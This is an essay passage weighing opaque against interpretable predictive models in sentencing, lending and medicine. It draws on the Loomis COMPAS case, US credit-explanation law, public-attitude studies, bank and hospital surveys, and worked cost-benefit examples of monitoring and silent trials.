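American courts have been more willing to accept a secret score. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

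Loomis appealed, arguing partly that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. An expert testified that the judge didn't know which population the score compared Loomis with. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). They held that a court may consider COMPAS within certain limits, and that the score had not been decisive because other factors independently supported the sentence. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, judges must now receive the scores with warnings about the formula's secrecy and the lack of validation in Wisconsin.

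The trial judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, in which case the score did Loomis no harm but was also of no use to the judge. If a score does determine the sentence in some other case, the defendant, like Glenn Rodríguez, will be unable to show how much a wrong answer mattered. A judge who is warned about secrecy knows to be careful but not what to be careful about. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The European procedure would at least have given a judge the formula.

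### Reasons for refusing credit

American law gives borrowers more explanation than it gave Loomis. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. This duty dates from the 1970s and applies equally whether a person or a model made the decision.

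The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to find the reasons in a scoring system. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for debt and 28 for income, while people who only just qualify average 35 and 32. She is 15 points short on debt and 4 short on income, so debt is the main reason. The lender must name the real factor even if its relevance isn't obvious, as with the age of a car. But the lender needn't say how the factor counted against her, so a notice that lists "length of residence" can leave out that hers was too short. This makes the notice less useful than a good counterfactual.

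An opaque model has no such points to compare, so lenders have to estimate them, often with methods like SHAP. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau added that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to confirm, which may be impossible for some models.

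The duty to give reasons is still law in 2026. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to rewrite parts of Regulation B concerned discrimination and would not change this duty. The circular is less secure because it is only the Bureau's interpretation, which the Bureau can withdraw without Congress's approval.

### Does the law forbid opaque models?

None of these laws bans a model for being opaque. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them, but it bans them for transparent models too. The 2022 circular comes closest to a general prohibition, but it depends on whether the lender can identify accurate reasons, not on the type of model.

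The laws make opaque models more expensive to use. A lender that uses one has to build a way to produce reasons, test whether they are accurate, and be ready to defend them to a regulator. With a scorecard or an EBM, the lender can get most of this directly from the model, though it still has to put the result in plain words. A bank might accept the extra cost for a large gain in accuracy, but on loans the gain may be small, like TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost.

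In medicine, the law adds much less to the drawbacks of opacity, because it gives patients fewer rights to an explanation. If a nurse decides what to do about a warning score, the decision isn't solely automated, so the right in the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply either, because it covers a list of fields, and the Act regulates most medical AI separately, as a product. If eCARTv5 missed a patient in a European hospital, these rules would probably not require the hospital to tell the family why the score had been low.

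## How should someone choose between an opaque and an interpretable model?

A bank that is considering an opaque model can weigh the extra legal work against the errors the model would avoid. It also has to allow for faults that nobody notices because nobody can read the model. A simple rule is to prefer the opaque model when

value of the errors it avoids > added expected harm from hidden faults + extra monitoring and legal costs

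Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its best interpretable model gets 9 per cent of them wrong, an opaque model gets 8 per cent wrong, and the average error costs £500. The opaque model avoids 1,000 errors, which saves £500,000. Suppose also that a serious hidden fault would cost £10 million. If opacity raises the probability of such a fault by 2 percentage points, it adds £200,000 of expected harm, and the opaque model is still the better choice. Above 5 points, the added harm exceeds £500,000 and the interpretable model is better. If the opaque model also requires an extra £200,000 of monitoring and legal work, that threshold falls to 3 points.

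An interpretable model can also have unnoticed faults, so the risk to count against an opaque model is only the added probability of such faults. Amsterdam officials could read their city's welfare model, but they still did not foresee that its bias would change direction in the pilot.

The lender can estimate some of these numbers fairly well. It can compare the models' error rates on past loans, though the gap may change with new applicants. It can roughly price an ordinary error, as long as it counts the losses to sound applicants it refuses as well as its own. But it can do little more than guess the added probability of a hidden fault, because known failures are a poor guide to hidden ones.

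It is therefore easier to work out the break-even probability and ask whether opacity could plausibly add that much to the chance of a fault. If the two error rates differed by only 0.01 percentage points, the gain would be £5,000 and the break-even point 0.05 percentage points, so the lender would have to be almost certain that opacity was harmless to choose the opaque model. If the worst fault would cost only £600,000, the original gain would justify the opaque model unless opacity added more than 83 percentage points. This second example fits Holm's case of low harm. Reasonable people can disagree about cases between these extremes.

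An average error rate can also hide a fault that the lender could have measured. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792, a large gap for lending models. But the network gave a disadvantaged group favourable decisions only 58 per cent as often as other applicants, compared with 67 per cent for the regression. For a corrected model, the figure was 84 per cent and the AUC was 0.765, so it was fairer on this measure and more accurate than the uncorrected regression. A lender can often fix a known fault in an opaque model, so the rule's most doubtful term concerns only the faults the lender doesn't know about.

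### When are good results enough?

A lender that can't estimate the chance of a hidden fault can still ask whether it would notice one in time. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (Rodu and Baiocchi, 2020) proposes four conditions for outcome reasoning, which means judging a model by its results alone. The alternative is model reasoning, in which people check a model's workings against what they know before using it.

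Outcome reasoning comes from contests such as the Netflix Prize, where teams made predictions from the same fixed data and the best score won. A bad prediction in a contest does no harm, and the team can try again. The four conditions describe real uses that are similar enough to a contest:

- Measurement: people can compare the predictions with what actually happens.
- Adaptability: they can correct the model soon enough for the correction to be useful.
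- Resilience: they can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime.
- Agnosis: they can accept a model that may conflict with their beliefs, including moral ones, about how it should work.

If any condition fails, Rodu and Baiocchi want model reasoning before anyone uses the model. The advertising and sentencing columns cover cases they discuss, and the other two columns apply their conditions to new cases.

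| | Advertising | Weather forecasting | Sepsis alerts | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Yes, with some random choice of adverts | Yes, within days | Partly, since treatment changes the outcome | Not for people in prison |
| Adaptability | Yes | Yes, except for rare extremes | Yes for the hospital, no for the patient | Poor, since rearrest can take years |
| Resilience | High | High for rain, low for hurricanes | Low | Very low |
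| Agnosis | Usually | Usually | Depends on who is asked | No |

Advertising passes only with some help. A website can record whether a visitor buys something after seeing an advert, but not what she would have done after seeing a different one. Rodu and Baiocchi suggest giving every advert some chance of appearing to each visitor, so that the site can compare the adverts' average sales among similar people.

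Weather forecasters test thousands of predictions a day and can use what they learn almost immediately. Rodu and Baiocchi contrast this with American presidential elections, which are four years apart. Voters' priorities change in that time, so forecasters may learn little from an error in one election that helps them predict the next. Record-breaking heat is more like an election, because there are few cases to learn from. This is a good reason to keep running physics-based forecasts alongside machine-learning ones.

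Sepsis alerts are harder to judge. If a nurse gives antibiotics after an alarm and the patient stays well, nobody can be sure whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. The answer also depends on whose interests count. Rodu and Baiocchi point out that a hospital might consult only its managers, or include doctors, nurses and patients. In their similar example of software that assesses mild symptoms, all four conditions may hold for an administrator who sees the results for many patients, but they don't hold for a single patient, who gets one prediction and can't benefit from a later correction.

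Sentencing is the least suitable use for an opaque model. A court that imprisons everyone above a certain score never finds out which of them would have reoffended if released. Rodu and Baiocchi also think the court owes the defendant a reason, and that even if a model predicted perfectly, people would need to know whether it did so by morally repugnant means. They imagine a court holding a contest between companies, in which a very complex model wins, a secret one comes second, and a public formula based on linear regression comes third. They would probably disqualify the winner, and they argue that only the third company has given the people involved a model they can assess for themselves.

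But publishing the formula doesn't show whether people imprisoned because of their scores would have reoffended, so the readable model's accuracy can't be measured for them either. A formula that fits everyone's beliefs can still be wrong, as the surgeons' theory of mastectomy was. The argument may therefore count against using any score to decide who goes to prison, and Rodu and Baiocchi doubt that doing so is wise.

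Their conditions also look too strict for breast screening, where people can tolerate few errors but the MASAI trial gives strong evidence for an opaque program. They argue that even a randomised trial isn't enough for the most serious decisions, since drug regulators typically want a detailed hypothesis about how a drug works. But doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works.

Rodu and Baiocchi relax the conditions for a study of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress. Researchers at the Pew Research Center labelled about 500 posts by hand, trained a classifier to find the other posts that mentioned sexual misconduct, and checked a few of its answers. Strictly speaking, the study doesn't meet the measurement condition, because the classifier was meant to save people from reading every post. But a mistake would do little harm, so a few checks were enough. The greater the possible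 harm, the more cases people should check, up to all of them.

### What people say they prefer

People say they want explanations when no trade-off is mentioned. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 Americans rated how important it was that people could explain an AI's decisions in 20 uses, even if the AI was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and those that only advised a person.

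Participants' answers changed when getting an explanation meant less accuracy. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high.

This supports black boxes less than it seems to. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have leaned the other way, and the effect of the stakes was tiny. Real choices are also unlike the ends of that slider, since a lender, for example, chooses between two models that are both fairly accurate. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing.

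Longer discussion produced a sharper split between medicine and other fields. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public. Over five days in 2019, the jurors questioned experts and then voted on which of three systems to use in four situations. In the criminal justice case, the AI would decide who was offered a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court, according to HERC, a health data research centre in Manchester.

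| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job applications | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

One juror compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't care what order the balls came out in. But an unsuccessful job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis.

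The two groups of cases were presented somewhat differently. A patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity spoke to the jurors about the medical cases, while people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, spoke about the others. The organisers also chose the accuracy figures to make the choices clear, so the votes don't show how much accuracy the jurors would give up for an explanation.

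The juries and the slider studies conflict less than they seem to. The slider studies covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not criminal justice, where the jurors cared most about explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not give everyone a right to an explanation in every situation. Vredenburgh could reply that a right protects the individual with a complaint, even if most other patients would prefer accuracy.

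Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI. The survey did not ask what the physicians would give up for explainability, so the result is more comparable to the parole ratings than to the jurors' votes.

### What organisations do

In a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63 per cent said they would accept a black box in exchange for better performance, returns or liquidity, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). The research firm FT Longitude conducted the survey in June and July 2026. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks, sponsored it.

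The banks have been slower to hand over decisions. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that all but one of the 300 used AI somewhere in their credit and risk decisions, but only 10 per cent of the executives said it made such decisions autonomously at scale. This doesn't show that banks avoid opaque models, since an employee can approve the output of a model she doesn't understand.

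Many banks also seem poorly prepared for a hidden fault. In the same survey, only 19 per cent monitored in real time for drift, meaning changes in a model's data or performance, and 42 per cent had no defined way to shut down a model that crossed preset limits. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, describes a Wolters Kluwer study with a much higher figure. Either figure is worrying if executives also want less transparent models.

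The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives a better picture of the models that firms use. Among the 118 British financial firms that responded, gradient-boosted trees were by far the most common type, with 32 per cent of uses. Of the firms using AI, 81 per cent applied some explanation method, most often a ranking of inputs or SHAP. Only 34 per cent of firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood the technology, and 46 per cent said they understood it partly. The main reason for this incomplete understanding was that outside companies had supplied some of the models, so at least part of the opacity may come from secrecy.

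These figures cover uses ranging from fraud detection to office software, and the firms rated 62 per cent of their uses as having low importance, so the figures don't show how often lenders use boosted trees to refuse applicants. Baesens and colleagues describe linear and logistic credit models as important references for regulators and the industry, while boosted trees, often with a post-hoc explanation, are standard when a lender wants a highly accurate score. A risk officer makes a similar case for combining approaches in *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* (Lu, 2026), which argues that governance limits full automation.

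Hospitals often use predictive models without testing them on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 65 per cent of American hospitals used such models, mostly from the company that supplied their health records system. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Without these checks, a hospital doesn't know how much accuracy it gains by accepting an opaque model.

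For a 2020 study, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Companies often described explanations as a way to be open with the public, but most of the explanations in use were for engineers fixing their own models. Helping engineers may be the better use, given how little explanations help people judge individual cases.

### Options between the two

A good first step is to build a good interpretable model and compare its accuracy with an opaque model's. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* recommends using the interpretable model as a benchmark and keeping it if the difference is insignificant. The article also claims that interpretable models lost no accuracy on almost 70 per cent of nearly 100 datasets. The underlying study found almost the opposite, but the opaque models' advantage was usually so small that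 the advice still makes sense.

The comparison is only useful if both models get the same inputs and a similar amount of work. It also helps to decide beforehand what size of gap to treat as negligible, as the heart survey researchers did. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a neural network may convince itself that a very small lead is important. The team should then convert the AUC gap into errors avoided at the cut-off it will use, because the decision rule uses that number.

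If the gap is large, the opaque model may help build a better interpretable one. In 2022, Hayden McTavish and colleagues used boosted trees to guess which questions a small decision tree should include, which cut the search time for a good tree by multiple orders of magnitude. People who take features from an opaque model should test them on new data before adding them to a scorecard, since most of the retina researchers' guesses failed such tests.

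A lender can also let the model decide the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to people. The lender's opaque model makes 8,000 errors a year. Suppose 3,000 of them are among the 10,000 cases it is least sure about, and staff can review each of those cases for £20 and reduce those errors to 2,000. The reviews cost £200,000 and prevent 1,000 errors that would have cost £500,000, the same number that switching to the opaque model prevented. The lender could do the same with its interpretable model, so it should compare the two with reviews included.

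There is some evidence from medicine that a model can help by deciding only the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to a person. Christian Leibig and colleagues simulated this with mammograms in 2022, using a network that was less accurate than radiologists when it worked alone. On images from outside its training data, the network decided 63 per cent of the cases and left the rest to a radiologist. Together they detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and gave fewer false alarms.

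The Bank of England found that some financial firms already use systems that make routine decisions but leave critical or ambiguous ones to people. But nobody reviews the routine cases in which the model is confident but wrong. A network that has learned a shortcut, for example, may be most confident where the shortcut misleads it. Firms should therefore also check a random sample of the confident decisions, and a larger sample where errors would do more harm.

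Before an opaque model affects anyone, an organisation can run it silently, recording its predictions on real cases without showing them to staff. Jethro Kwong and colleagues did this at a children's hospital in Toronto with a model that used ultrasound images to identify infants with a blocked kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing, but the bad predictions did not affect any child's treatment. The researchers traced the problem partly to differences between the trial patients and those used in development, and a revised model did much better.

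A silent trial also avoids the measurement problem with sepsis alerts, because a prediction that nobody sees can't change how nurses treat the patient. It works less well for loans, because the lender only learns whether applicants repay if its current model accepts them, so it can't check a new model's predictions for those the current one rejected. The lender could lend to a small random share of them, as the website shows some adverts at random, and treat the extra defaults as the price of the information.

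A short trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000 and the lender runs the model silently for a month on about 8,300 applications, there is a 43 per cent chance that none of them triggers it. The trial also can't show whether staff would follow the model's advice too readily or ignore it.

The lender therefore has to keep monitoring the model after launch. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021 how the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the score was raising false alarms. The hospital could do this without knowing the formula because staff could see the alarms and a committee had the authority to stop them.

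Loan defaults take months or years to appear, so a bank can't monitor accuracy in real time. It can watch for sudden changes in applicants or approval rates, and check each group's errors later. It can also keep the interpretable model ready as a replacement, so turning off the opaque one doesn't stop all lending.

Faster detection can change which model is the better choice. Suppose the £10 million fault does £500,000 of damage a month and would normally continue for 20 months. If monitoring caught it after four months, the damage would be £2 million. Even if this monitoring cost an extra £200,000 a year, the lender should prefer the opaque model unless opacity raises the probability of the fault by more than 15 percentage points.
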